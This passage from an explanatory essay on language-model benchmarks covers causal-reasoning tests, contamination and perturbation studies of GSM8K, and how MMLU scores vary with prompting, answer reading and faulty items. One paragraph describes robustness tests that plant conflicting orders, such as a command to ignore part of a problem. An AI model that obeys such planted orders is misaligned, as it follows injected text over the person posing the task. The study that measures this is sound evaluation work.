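|---|---|---|---|
| Finding cause and effect in a pair of events | 79.1% | 83.0% (explicit function) | +9.0 points (three-shot) |
| Average treatment effect | 54.8% | 92.8% (hand-written reasoning) | +25.0 points (three-shot) |
| Effect of the treatment on the treated | 40.9% | 89.9% (hand-written reasoning) | +30.4 points (hand-written reasoning) |
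| Probability of sufficiency | 12.6% | 46.8% (hand-written reasoning) | +6.9 points (hand-written reasoning) |

The "effect of the treatment on the treated" is a treatment's effect on those who received it, such as people who chose to join a training scheme. The "probability of sufficiency" is the chance that a treatment would have produced an outcome in cases where neither occurred.

No prompt was best on every task. Prompts with three examples and prompts with hand-written reasoning generally helped most, but on the probability of sufficiency, only hand-written reasoning gained more than 0.2 points on average. The choice of prompt could also change which model came first. On one of the counterfactual scenarios, Koala, a 13-billion-parameter model, got the highest score overall when it was given three examples.

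The zero-shot prompts barely improved on the basic one. Models that did well with the basic prompt tended to do well with the zero-shot and adversarial prompts too, so an evaluator with little money could probably skip some of those prompts. Scores on prompts with three examples or hand-written reasoning were harder to predict from scores on the basic prompt.

GPT-4's average of 54.8% on questions about average treatment effects suggests that it struggles with the subject, while its 92.8% with hand-written reasoning in the prompt suggests near mastery. Because that reasoning shows the model how to solve such a problem, the higher score is good evidence that GPT-4 could follow a method, but weaker evidence that it knew when to use it.

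Some of these prompts make less sense for today's models. *METER* (2026), a newer test of causal reasoning, uses zero-shot and few-shot prompts, each with and without a request for a chain of thought. For models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, it omits the request because they reason without being asked.

### Newer models and the trouble with templates

Benchmark makers who use templates know the right answer to every item, can vary the size of the graph or the names of the nodes, and can produce new items when the old ones leak into training data. But the items all sound alike. Chen and colleagues call this a "double-edged sword" because similar wording tests whether a model notices small differences between questions, but also limits what the test can show.

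Recent work on CLadder suggests that the problem is more serious than a lack of variety. Like CaLM, CLadder generates causal questions from templates, and CaLM includes five of its ten question types. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) generated 9,866 new CLadder questions, all with yes-or-no answers. GPT-4 scored 71.0%, while GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both with reasoning on, scored 94.7% and 93.5%.

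The researchers then trained a random forest, a simple statistical method that combines many decision trees, on surface features of the questions, such as the first two probabilities and whether the word "increase" appears. It scored 86.8%, compared with 81.4% for GPT-5.5 without reasoning. On questions about average treatment effects, it scored 96.8%, because comparing the first two probabilities nearly always gives the right answer, as it does in the sleep example.

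The random forest scored 100% on questions about collider bias, the misleading link that appears between two causes when an analyst looks only at cases that share their effect. For example, if a hospital admits people with breathing problems and people with broken bones, the two conditions may seem related among its patients. CLadder's program always assigns the answer "no" to "Does X affect Y?" and "yes" to "Does X not affect Y?", so the answer depends only on the wording. CaLM uses CLadder's questions for its collider bias scenario. GPT-4 scored 97.8% on them when its prompt included solved examples with hand-written reasoning, and it may have picked up the pattern from those examples.

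Clarke and colleagues argue that newer models have probably seen CLadder questions in training and learned such patterns. They removed the causal graph and background information from the questions, and five leading models lost only 0.6 to 4.2 points. When they removed probabilities needed for the calculation, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance.

These results show that CLadder is a poor test of causal reasoning, but they don't show that the models can't reason causally. If a question can be answered without the graph, a model that understands graphs perfectly will also do well without it. Two of the study's other results suggest that memorised patterns don't fully explain the scores. Turning on reasoning raised GPT-5.5's score by 13 points, which suggests that working through the problem helped. Even with reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 69.7% on the collider questions,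 where knowing the pattern is enough to get full marks.

Clarke and colleagues also tested the models on CounterBench, a set of counterfactual questions with abstract variable names. The commercial models all scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, where guessing would give 50%, while the random forest scored 79.1%. The researchers take this as evidence that the models' skill on CLadder doesn't transfer. They may be right, but it is odd that GPT-5.6 Sol did no better than GPT-3.5, and that both did much worse than a random forest, which doesn't understand the questions. Ambiguous wording or an unusual convention in the answer key could also produce these scores, and someone would have to read the models' reasoning to find out.

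Clarke and colleagues suggest that benchmark makers keep the generator and its questions private, or always report the score of a simple program trained on the public questions. Reporting that score takes little effort, and would have shown immediately that 80% on CLadder is not impressive. Asking for numerical answers, as CaLM does in Mathematical mode, also makes many shortcuts useless.

### Fine-tuning, two years later

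CaLM did not test fine-tuning, so its 2024 results can't show whether a model that failed lacked the ability or only needed some training. Chen, Chen and Lu, two of whom had worked on CaLM, studied this question in February 2026. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 3,500 questions made with CaLM's method and tested it on seven of CaLM's numerical tasks.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
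| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.8% |
| OpenAI o3 | 55.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) | 57.0% |
| 14-billion model before training | 27.2% |
| After fine-tuning on worked solutions | 70.2% |
| After reinforcement learning | 93.5% |

During reinforcement learning, the model tried each question several times, and training reinforced the attempts that ended in a correct answer in the right format.

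The training and test questions come from the same kind of generator, so the model could have learned patterns specific to that generator, a concern Clarke and colleagues raise about CLadder. Chen, Chen and Lu checked for this with altered tests. One contained only problems like the sleep example, where a third variable affects both the treatment and the outcome, so simple subtraction gives the wrong answer. The small trained model scored 86.5% on these, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 40.7%. This is fairly good evidence that the small model had learned to adjust for the third variable, at least in problems of this type.

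The low scores of the untrained models are harder to interpret. Qwen3-235B scored 0.4% on questions about average treatment effects, while the much smaller 14-billion-parameter model scored 59.4% before any training. The gap probably has more to do with the format of the answers than with causal reasoning.

The answer key may also contain errors. OpenAI's o3 scored 84% on average treatment effects but only 30% on the effect of the treatment on the treated, although the calculation is often just as easy. In one example of the second kind, with randomly connected variables, "traffic congestion" affects "appearance". The probability that appearance is high is 0.4358 when congestion is low and 0.0511 when congestion is high. The question is whether, in cases with low congestion, appearance would have been more likely to be high if congestion had been high. The probability would have fallen, so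 the answer should be "no", but the reference answer is "yes", with an effect of 0.3847.

A model that subtracts in the opposite order gets −0.3847, and exact match marks it wrong. The small model's score on this task rose from 21% to 90%, but if many items have this problem, part of what it learned in training was the answer key's conventions. For one of the altered tests, a language model rephrased all the questions. The rephrased traffic question asks whether the probability would be reduced, which makes "yes" correct. DeepSeek-R1's average score was 8.2 points higher on the rephrased test than on the original.

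## GSM8K and the question of what a test measures

School mathematics looks like an easier target than causal reasoning because the problems are familiar, the answer is a single number, and most adults can check it. The best-known benchmark of this kind is GSM8K (Grade School Math 8K), a set of about 8,500 word problems. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). Models have since gone from failing most of the problems to solving nearly all of them, but researchers still disagree about what the scores show.

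### One problem, three skills

Hired writers produced the GSM8K problems, sometimes starting from suggestions by GPT-3. About 7,500 are for training and 1,319 are for testing. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and Cobbe and colleagues thought a bright middle-school student should be able to solve them all. They told the writers to avoid reusing templates, a common fault in earlier collections.

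In one of the paper's examples, Tina buys three 12-packs of soda for a party of six people, including herself. Half of them drink three sodas each, two drink four each, and one drinks five. How many sodas are left?

sodas bought = 3 × 12 = 36

sodas drunk = (3 × 3) + (2 × 4) + 5 = 22

sodas left = 36 − 22 = 14

The reference answer is 11 because the written solution adds a stray 3 to the sodas drunk, bringing that total to 25. Exact match would therefore mark the correct answer, 14, as wrong.

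The problem mixes three skills. A model has to read it correctly, which includes knowing that a 12-pack holds twelve sodas and that "half" means three people. It then has to work out which steps to take and do the arithmetic. Cobbe and colleagues thought the main difficulty was in the reading and reasoning. Because their models often made arithmetic mistakes, the researchers trained them to use a calculator. Whenever a model wrote a calculation in a special format, a program filled in the result.

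Arithmetic is therefore a confounder, which the researchers removed through elicitation. Another team may test its model without a calculator and get a lower score for that reason alone. Bean and colleagues suggest removing the confounder through scoring instead. The model would answer with an expression, such as 36 − (3 × 3 + 2 × 4 + 5), and the grading program would calculate the result, so every model would get the same help.

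### From fine-tuning to chain of thought

Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 models on the training problems and their written solutions. The fine-tuned model then wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and a second model, called a verifier, learned to predict which of them ended in the right answer. In the test, the system again wrote 100 solutions per problem and submitted the one the verifier rated highest. According to OpenAI, this nearly doubled the accuracy of fine-tuning alone, to 55%. A small group of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60% on the same problems.

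Cobbe and colleagues estimated that a model would need 10^16 parameters, over 50,000 times as many as GPT-3, to reach 80% through fine-tuning alone. The estimate soon mattered less because a change in elicitation raised scores without further training. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight solved problems in the prompt. Google's PaLM scored 17.9% when the examples contained only answers and 56.9% when they also contained the reasoning steps.

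| Year | Model | Elicitation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | GPT-3, 6 billion parameters | Fine-tuning to give only the answer | 5.2% |
| 2021 | GPT-3, 6 billion parameters | Fine-tuning on full solutions | 20.6% |
| 2021 | GPT-3 | Fine-tuning and a verifier | 55% |
| 2022 | PaLM, 540 billion parameters | Few-shot, answers only | 17.9% |
| 2022 | PaLM, 540 billion parameters | Few-shot, chain of thought | 56.9% |
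| 2022 | PaLM, 540 billion parameters | Few-shot, chain of thought and calculator | 58.6% |

Fine-tuning on thousands of problems may teach a skill as well as reveal it, but eight examples can't have taught PaLM much mathematics. The model must already have had most of the ability when it scored 17.9%. However, the version of PaLM with 8 billion parameters did slightly worse with a chain of thought.

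These experiments also help to separate the three skills. The calculator raised PaLM's score by only 1.7 points, so arithmetic caused only a small part of its errors. Wei and colleagues read 45 wrong answers from a medium-sized PaLM and attributed 20 to misunderstanding the problem, 18 to a missing step, and 7 to other causes. In one problem, Tracy cuts a 4-foot wire into 6-inch pieces. The medium-sized model multiplied 4 by 6 and got 24 pieces, while the largest PaLM converted feet to inches and got the correct answer, 8. At least for PaLM in 2022, GSM8K mostly tested what Cobbe and colleagues intended it to test.

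### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues use GSM8K as the worked example in their review of construct validity. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers, published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, for keywords. This left 2,189 papers, which GPT-4o mini cut to 522 before 29 experts made the final selection of 445. One expert answered questions about each paper, and a second read 46 of the papers as a check. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so the review's percentages depend partly on judgement.

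The review divides a benchmark into four elements:

- **Phenomenon:** the ability of interest. For GSM8K this is multi-step mathematical reasoning.
- **Task:** what the model has to do, here giving short answers to school word problems.
- **Metric:** the scoring rule, here exact match.
- **Claim:** what the researchers conclude about the phenomenon from the scores.

The phenomenon and the task together correspond to the target. Elicitation has no element of its own, which is a weakness because elicitation accounts for all of PaLM's 39-point improvement. But including the claim is useful because the same score is weaker evidence for a more ambitious conclusion.

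Of the 445 papers, 78.2% define the phenomenon they want to measure. The reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions contested, as with "harmlessness", which people understand in many ways. Only 16.0% of the papers use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In 27.0%, the researchers chose at least some items because they were easy to get, which can distort the target. For instance, an exam that bans calculators uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on it won't predict how well the model handles harder numbers.

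Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is generally valid as a test of grade-school maths. They praise its varied problems and repeated runs, but wish Cobbe and colleagues, who made it, had measured how much each problem depends on reading and how much on reasoning. They also note that Cobbe and colleagues did no error analysis. Later researchers did, and their lists of error types helped to improve models. The reviewers' main reservations are that contamination has probably raised scores over time and that people sometimes treat maths scores as a measure of general logical reasoning.

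### Contamination and newly written problems

Developers train language models on huge amounts of web text, and GSM8K's problems and answers have been online since 2021. Many developers delete training text that shares long runs of words with a benchmark, but this can miss paraphrases. Benchmark makers can help by adding a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that makes copies easy to find, or by keeping some items private. Bean and colleagues recommend both for GSM8K.

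The most direct way to measure the effect is to write new problems of the same kind. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), at the data company Scale AI, did this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Their test, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems, all written by people. They used the same prompt and scoring for GSM8K and GSM1k, so only the problems differed.

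The comparison works only if the new problems in GSM1k are as hard as the old ones in GSM8K. Zhang and colleagues matched the number of steps and the size of the answers, then tested both sets on people. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Another group solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones in 15 minutes, which suggests GSM1k is, if anything, slightly easier.

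Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems. Sampling error alone could produce a gap of about three points between two sets of this size, so the largest drops are probably real. Microsoft's Phi models and most of Mistral's did worse on the new problems at almost every size. The leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, did about equally well on both sets.

Models that gave a higher probability to the text of GSM8K, a sign that they had seen it, tended to show larger drops, but the correlation was only 0.36. The Llemma models, whose training data is public, had seen a few GSM8K problems but showed hardly any drop. Another model showed one of the largest drops even though it gave GSM8K's text a fairly low probability. Developers can also fit a model to a benchmark indirectly, by training on similar problems or by releasing whichever version scores best.

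Memorising answers can't explain most of the scores. Contamination had inflated Phi-2's score, and the model lost 6% on new problems, but it still solved more than half of them, about as many as a Llama model with over 25 times as many parameters.

### Changing the names and numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K test problems into templates and filled each one with new names and numbers 50 times. This gave 50 sets of 100 problems, each needing the same steps as the original.

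Scores varied from set to set, with a gap between the best and worst sets of more than 12 points for Google's Gemma2-9B and around 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Of the 25 models, 21 scored above the middle of their own range on the original problems, which may be due to contamination. GPT-4o's average drop from the original problems was negligible, though. Changing the numbers had more effect than changing the names.

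In a further experiment, the researchers added a clause that sounds relevant but isn't. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit small. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Every model did worse on such problems, and Phi-3-mini's score fell by over 65%. Only some models' scores recovered when the prompt included eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra clause.

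Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that language models can't do genuine logical reasoning and instead imitate solutions from their training data. They argue that a schoolchild who understood the mathematics wouldn't be confused by a new name or number.

The variation between sets is weak evidence for this. Suppose a model, like a child who makes careless mistakes, has an 80% chance of solving any problem, whatever the names and numbers. Its score on 100 problems would have a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 points, and the best of 50 such sets would typically beat the worst by about 18 points. Chance could therefore produce gaps as large as the ones the researchers found.

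The drop from the original problems is harder to dismiss as chance, which should raise scores as often as it lowers them. But all 25 models were tested on the same 100 original problems, so if those were slightly easier than the new versions, most models' scores would drop together. The GSM1k results also count against the strong form of the claim, since even the models with the largest drops solved many new problems.

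The kiwi problem shows a weakness, though perhaps in reading the question. School problems rarely contain useless numbers, and a solver who has learned this may assume that the small kiwis matter. Apart from that assumption, o1-mini's working was correct. The result supports the claim that these models were easily distracted, which matters in practice, but it doesn't show that they couldn't reason.

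### Corrected answers

GSM8K's answer key also limits what a high score can show. After their first round of corrections, Cobbe and colleagues had workers solve some of the problems again, and the workers still disagreed on 1.7% of them. That rate mattered little when the best system scored 55%, but it matters a great deal when scores are near 100%.

Suppose that 22 of the 1,319 test problems (1.7%) have wrong answers in the key, and that every good model is marked wrong on all of them. Of two hypothetical models, A also fails 10 sound problems and B fails 30. They score 97.6% and 96.1%. The difference looks small, but B makes three times as many real mistakes.

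*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow et al., 2025) revised items from fifteen popular benchmarks to remove wrong labels and ambiguous questions. GSM8K-Platinum is its corrected version of GSM8K. Correcting an answer key changes neither the prompt nor the model, so any failures that remain are more likely to be the model's own. The paper found that the leading models of early 2025 still failed some elementary word problems and consistently got certain types wrong. Without the corrections, someone could easily have blamed these failures on wrong labels. Faulty answer keys also affect other benchmarks, including the general-knowledge test MMLU.

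### Graded changes in 2026

The newest experiment on these problems is *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, August 2026). It altered the same 100 problems that Mirzadeh and colleagues used, in seven ways at five levels each. Six kinds of change keep the numbers and the correct answer. The seventh makes the question unanswerable, and the model should say that it can't be answered. Automatic checks, some of them by language models, rejected about a fifth of the altered problems and left 4,473.

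The table gives results for five of the seven kinds of change. The scores in every row but the first are weighted averages that give more weight to problems whose text changed more.

| Change to the problem | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0 | 94.3 | 89.3 | 72.3 |
| Paraphrase | 96.5 | 91.7 | 86.7 | 68.5 |
| Spelling and typing errors | 98.9 | 93.5 | 85.3 | 47.2 |
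| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6 | 94.7 | 68.3 | 72.9 |
| Conflicting instructions | 87.1 | 74.0 | 69.2 | 56.1 |
| No possible answer | 69.5 | 66.2 | 70.9 | 76.8 |

Irrelevant sentences badly affected GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, but hardly affected o4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash, so distraction doesn't seem to be a permanent flaw of language models. The comparison with the kiwi problem is rough because the added sentences and prompts were different.

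The last two rows of the table have less to do with mathematics. The conflict tests add orders to the problem, such as a command to ignore part of it, and a model that obeys gets the answer wrong. This mainly tests whose instructions a model follows. On the unanswerable questions, the models nearly always noticed missing information, but three of the four noticed an impossible premise only 7% or 8% of the time. The prompt asked for a final number, which may have discouraged objections, although the models still pointed out missing information when given the same prompt.

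Golsefid also reports that o4-mini's average falls from 98% on the original problems to 65% at the highest level of change. The highest level includes the impossible premises, so its average combines solving problems with refusing to solve them, and much of the fall comes from the second. The difference between the two averages therefore doesn't measure a decline in arithmetic alone.

None of these four models is among the leading models of December 2026, which now work on research mathematics. GSM8K is saturated. Zhang and colleagues already noted scores above 95% in June 2024, and o4-mini's 98% is about as high as the original answer key allows. The problems are still useful for testing small models and for experiments like Golsefid's.

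### Estimating an ability from many tests

All these experiments examine one benchmark at a time. Kearns, who also worked on the review of 445 benchmarks, tries to estimate abilities from many sets of scores at once. Psychologists do something similar with latent factor models, which treat each test score as a noisy sign of an underlying ability. In simplified form:

score on a test = weight of the test × ability + error

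If a model does well on most maths tests but badly on one with a faulty answer key, the method can attribute the bad result to error. But larger language models tend to do better at nearly everything, and Kearns found that the main "ability" the method finds is largely a stand-in for the number of parameters. Computer scientists have a rival method based on scaling laws, formulas that predict performance from a model's size. It doesn't account for error in the scores, so researchers using it can mistake the quirks of particular benchmarks for abilities.

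Kearns's method, the structured capabilities model, combines the scaling-law and latent factor approaches. A language model's size helps predict its abilities, and its abilities predict its scores, with some error. On results from a public leaderboard, the method predicted scores on new tasks more accurately than the scaling-law method did, and it fitted the data better than the latent factor model after allowing for complexity.

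Kearns argues that, by the law of large numbers, combining many measurements should improve the estimate. This holds only if the errors are mostly independent. If every maths benchmark consists of word problems in English, good readers will do better on all of them, and the estimated "mathematical ability" will partly reflect reading ability. Statistics can show that some tests measure something in common, but someone still has to read the items to work out what it is.

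### Narrow and broad targets

A narrow target, such as solving school word problems with whole-number answers, is fairly easy to measure. Researchers can agree on what counts as an item, write a thousand more, and grade the answers automatically. But few people need a model to solve such problems. As Kearns points out, people want to know whether a model can do their taxes or teach their children mathematics.

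A broad target such as mathematical reasoning is closer to what people want to measure, but it is much harder to test. Experts may disagree about what it includes, no set of items covers all of it, and realistic tasks often have long answers that are expensive to grade. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks in the review used complete real-world tasks.

GSM8K consists of school maths problems, but Cobbe and colleagues described them as useful for probing "informal reasoning", which is a much broader ability. Much of the later argument is about the difference between the two. Mirzadeh and colleagues think that a model that can reason should still solve a problem when an irrelevant clause is added, and Golsefid's tests also require a model to notice when a question makes no sense. A model could solve ordinary school problems without meeting either requirement, but both matter for a maths tutor or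 a tax adviser.

Benchmark makers can widen the target by adding such requirements one at a time and reporting a separate score for each. This takes more work than publishing one percentage, and it still leaves out requirements that nobody has thought of. But a school can then reject a model that often fails when a question includes irrelevant details, while a company with clean, well-formed questions can ignore this weakness.

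## MMLU, where prompting and answer reading changed the score

Broad targets usually take a lot of work to grade, but a multiple-choice exam is easy because the grader only has to see which option the model chose. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) used this format for MMLU, a test of knowledge and problem solving in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected its 15,908 four-option questions from free online sources, such as practice papers for the US medical licensing exam.

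GPT-3 scored 43.9%, while guessing would give 25%. People hired online, with no special training, scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert performance at about 89.8%, but they partly guessed this figure because they had no exam statistics for some subjects.

### Three programs for the same test

In 2023 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, ran a public ranking called the Open LLM Leaderboard. Users noticed that Meta's LLaMA had a much lower MMLU score there than in Meta's own paper. To find out why, the company ran eight models through three programs: the original code from MMLU's makers, the HELM version, and the evaluation harness of EleutherAI, a non-profit research lab. The leaderboard used the harness. The results come from Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*

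| Model | Original code | HELM | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0% | 47.1% | 37.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| RedPajama-7B | 26.9% | 27.5% | 34.0% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

Falcon-40B ranked first under the harness and third under the other two. The harness also narrowed the range of scores. It lowered the best model's score by 15 points and raised the scores of the weakest models, which were close to chance under the original code, by several points.

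All three programs used similar prompts, with five solved examples before each question. HELM and the harness both added the word "Question:", and the harness also added "Choices:" and left out the opening line that names the subject. The programs differed more in how they determined which option the model had chosen.

### One item, read in three ways

One MMLU question asks how glucose gets into a muscle cell, and the reference answer is A. The probabilities below are invented. The second column shows how likely the model is to continue the prompt with each letter, and the third shows how likely it is to then write that option's text.

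| Option | Letter | Text after the letter | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. via protein transporters called GLUT4 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| B. only in the presence of insulin | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.080 |
| C. via hexokinase | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.040 |
| D. via monocarboxylic acid transporters | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.006 |

Suppose also that the model's most likely next word is "The", with a probability of 0.35, because it tends to answer in a full sentence.

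1. **The original code** compares the probabilities of the four letters and ignores everything else. A has the highest, so the model gets the mark.
2. **HELM** lets the model write its most likely token and compares that with the reference. The model writes "The", which isn't the letter A, so it gets no mark.
3. **The harness**, in the version the leaderboard used, compares the probabilities of the complete answers, letter and text together. B has the highest product, so the model gets no mark.

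The original code and HELM score an answer differently only when the model gives some other word a higher probability than any of the four letters. The five solved examples make this rare by showing the model what to write, which is probably why the two columns of scores are so close.

The harness adds logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities, which gives the same order:

log P(answer) = log p(first token) + log p(second token) + …

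Every extra token lowers the sum, so long answers are at a disadvantage. Evaluators can correct for this by dividing the sum by the number of tokens. If answer A has 12 tokens and answer B has 8, A gets −3.51 / 12 = −0.29 and B gets −2.53 / 8 = −0.32. A now has the higher score, so the harness marks the model's answer correct.

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, who develop the harness, describe two other corrections in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024). One divides the answer's log probability by the answer's length in bytes, since models split text into tokens differently. The other subtracts the log probability the answer has without the question, so that a stock phrase such as "only in the presence of insulin" gets no advantage from being common.

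### Elicitation or scoring?

One way to classify these differences is to check whether a saved run can be re-scored. An evaluator who has saved the next-token probabilities can calculate both the original score and HELM's from the same run, so the difference between those two rules looks like scoring. The harness's rule also requires the probability of each option's text, which means feeding the options through the model, and that looks more like elicitation.

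But this classification is a convention, because the same calculation counts as elicitation if the software does it before the model answers and as scoring if it does it afterwards. Suppose the evaluator blocks every token except A, B, C and D, and then lets the model write its answer. Most people would call that elicitation, because it changes what the model can produce. Yet the model would write A in the glucose example, and its answer would match the original code's result on every item, since both methods pick the most likely of the four letters. Hugging Face also says that comparing only the four letters may help weak models too much by ruling out all their other answers.

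The convention does little harm if evaluators report the prompt and the reading rule together, but it can mislead if they change both and attribute the score change to only one. The harness differed from the original code in both its prompt and its reading rule, so Hugging Face's table can't show how much of LLaMA-65B's 15-point loss came from each.

Biderman and colleagues found even larger effects on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions. They compared a "cloze" format, which works much like HELM's separate method, with MMLU's format of lettered options. On the harder ARC questions, Mistral-7B scored 50.1% with the cloze format and 72.4% with letters. GPT-NeoX-20B did better with the cloze format. On the easier questions, it scored 72.4% with cloze and 26.5% with letters, and its outputs showed that it wasn't following the lettered format. Biderman and colleagues suggest that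 if letters had been the standard from the start, researchers might have concluded that GPT-NeoX's training data was worthless.

### The key problem

Biderman and colleagues trace much of this trouble to what they call the "key problem", which is that a grader has to recognise the same answer when a model words it in different ways. The best automatic tools for doing this are language models, which are also what the benchmark is testing.

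They describe three ways to handle this problem. Evaluators can restrict the possible answers so a simple program can check them, as MMLU does. They can use an automatic measure of similarity, such as word overlap or a judge model, though all of these make mistakes. Or they can pay people to grade the answers, which is slow and expensive. Multiple choice avoids most of the problem, but the glucose example shows that some of it remains. If the model's sentence continues "The GLUT4 transporter carries it", the answer is right, but HELM's rule doesn't count it as correct.

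Since no approach is correct in every case, Biderman and colleagues want evaluators to publish the exact code they used. If they can't, they should report their full prompts, how much they tuned them and on which models, the settings for generating text, and the rules for extracting answers. Prompts alone aren't enough, partly because they don't show how scores are averaged. MMLU's official script averages over questions, so professional law, with 1,534 of the 14,042 test questions, makes up about 11% of the score. Averaging over subjects would reduce that to less than 2%. According to Biderman and colleagues, this choice can change a score by several points, and papers often don't report it.

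When common practices differ, the harness prioritizes whatever the companies that train models agree on. This is practical because outsiders often can't rerun those companies' models and have to copy their methods to compare results. But it is in tension with the same paper's complaint that developers "grade their own homework".

EleutherAI's contributors soon changed the harness to match the original code, and Hugging Face updated its leaderboard. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) later reported new tests of the major models, using HELM's standard prompt for all but Claude, and compared the results with the developers' own figures.

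### MMLU-Redux and the faulty items

Better prompts and rules for reading answers can't fix a faulty question. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 random questions from each subject, tracing them to their original sources where possible, and sort the faults into five classes. The percentages are estimates for the whole of MMLU.

| Fault | Example | Share of items |
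|---|---|---|
| Unclear question | It refers to an "equation 16" that isn't there | 2.47% |
| Unclear options | One option has been split into two | 0.44% |
| No correct answer | The right option disappeared when five were cut to four | 0.62% |
| Several correct answers | Another option means the same as the reference answer | 1.54% |
| Wrong reference answer | The source gives B, but MMLU gives C | 1.42% |
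| Total | | 6.49% |

The faults were concentrated in a few subjects. In virology, 57 of the 100 questions were faulty, 33 of them because of a wrong reference answer. Logical fallacies had 26 and college chemistry 25, while nine subjects had none.

On virology, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 60% on all the questions and 91% on the sound ones. Gema and colleagues stress that removing faulty items also changed the rankings, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because only 43 virology questions were sound and a difference of one question moved Claude from first place to fifth. On human sexuality, GPT-4's score apparently drops from 91% to 43% when the faulty items are removed. Their removal can't have caused this drop. Only 17 of the 100 questions were faulty, so a model that scored 91% overall must have answered at least 85% of the sound ones correctly. Something else must have differed between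 the two measurements.

In professional law and formal logic, some models did at least as well on the faulty items as on the sound ones. Gema and colleagues see this as possible evidence that the models had memorised MMLU's answers. But most of the faulty items here have several correct answers, so a model can also match the reference answer through proper reasoning and a little luck.

### What MMLU-Pro changed

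By mid-2024 the leading models all scored between 86% and 89% on MMLU. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) built a harder version, *MMLU-Pro*, with 12,032 questions. They ran eight small models on MMLU and dropped the 5,886 questions that more than four of them got right. They added questions from other sources, many of which need several steps of calculation. GPT-4 Turbo wrote extra options, meant to be wrong, to bring each question up to ten, and experts removed those that turned out to be correct. About 83% of the questions kept all ten.

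GPT-4o fell from 88.7% on MMLU to 72.6% on MMLU-Pro. The lower odds of guessing correctly explain little of this drop. If GPT-4o could answer 85% of MMLU's questions and picked at random on the rest, it would score about 89% with MMLU's four options and 86.5% with MMLU-Pro's ten. The rest of the drop must come from harder questions and more plausible wrong options.

The filter can keep questions with wrong reference answers because they look like hard questions. Wang and colleagues' experts found wrong answers in 350 of the 8,051 MMLU questions that had passed the filter, or roughly 4%, compared with Gema and colleagues' estimate of 1.42% for the whole test. The experts removed the faults they found, but Gema and colleagues report that some remain.

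The new questions also changed how much a chain of thought helps:

| Model | MMLU, direct answer | MMLU, chain of thought | MMLU-Pro, direct answer | MMLU-Pro, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.2% | 88.7% | 53.5% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.7% | 86.5% | 48.4% | 63.7% |
| Phi-3-medium | 78.0% | 79.4% | 47.5% | 55.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 66.6% | 62.7% | 31.5% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-7B | 66.0% | 62.4% | 27.0% | 33.7% |

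On MMLU, chain-of-thought prompting made little difference to the strong models and hurt the weak ones. On MMLU-Pro, it helped all five models, and GPT-4o gained 19 points. How much harder MMLU-Pro appears therefore depends on elicitation. GPT-4o scored 34 points lower on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU with direct answers, but only 16 points lower with a chain of thought.

Chain-of-thought prompting also requires a new rule for extracting the answer, since the answer comes at the end of a long text. Wang and colleagues' program tries two patterns and, if both fail, picks an option at random. A model therefore gets credit for about a tenth of the answers that neither pattern matches, whereas a stricter program would mark them all wrong.

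Wang and colleagues tried 24 reasonable prompts on both MMLU and MMLU-Pro. The choice of prompt typically moved a model's score by 4 or 5 points on MMLU, with a maximum of 11, and by about 2 points on MMLU-Pro, with a maximum of 3.7.

### Both tests in 2026

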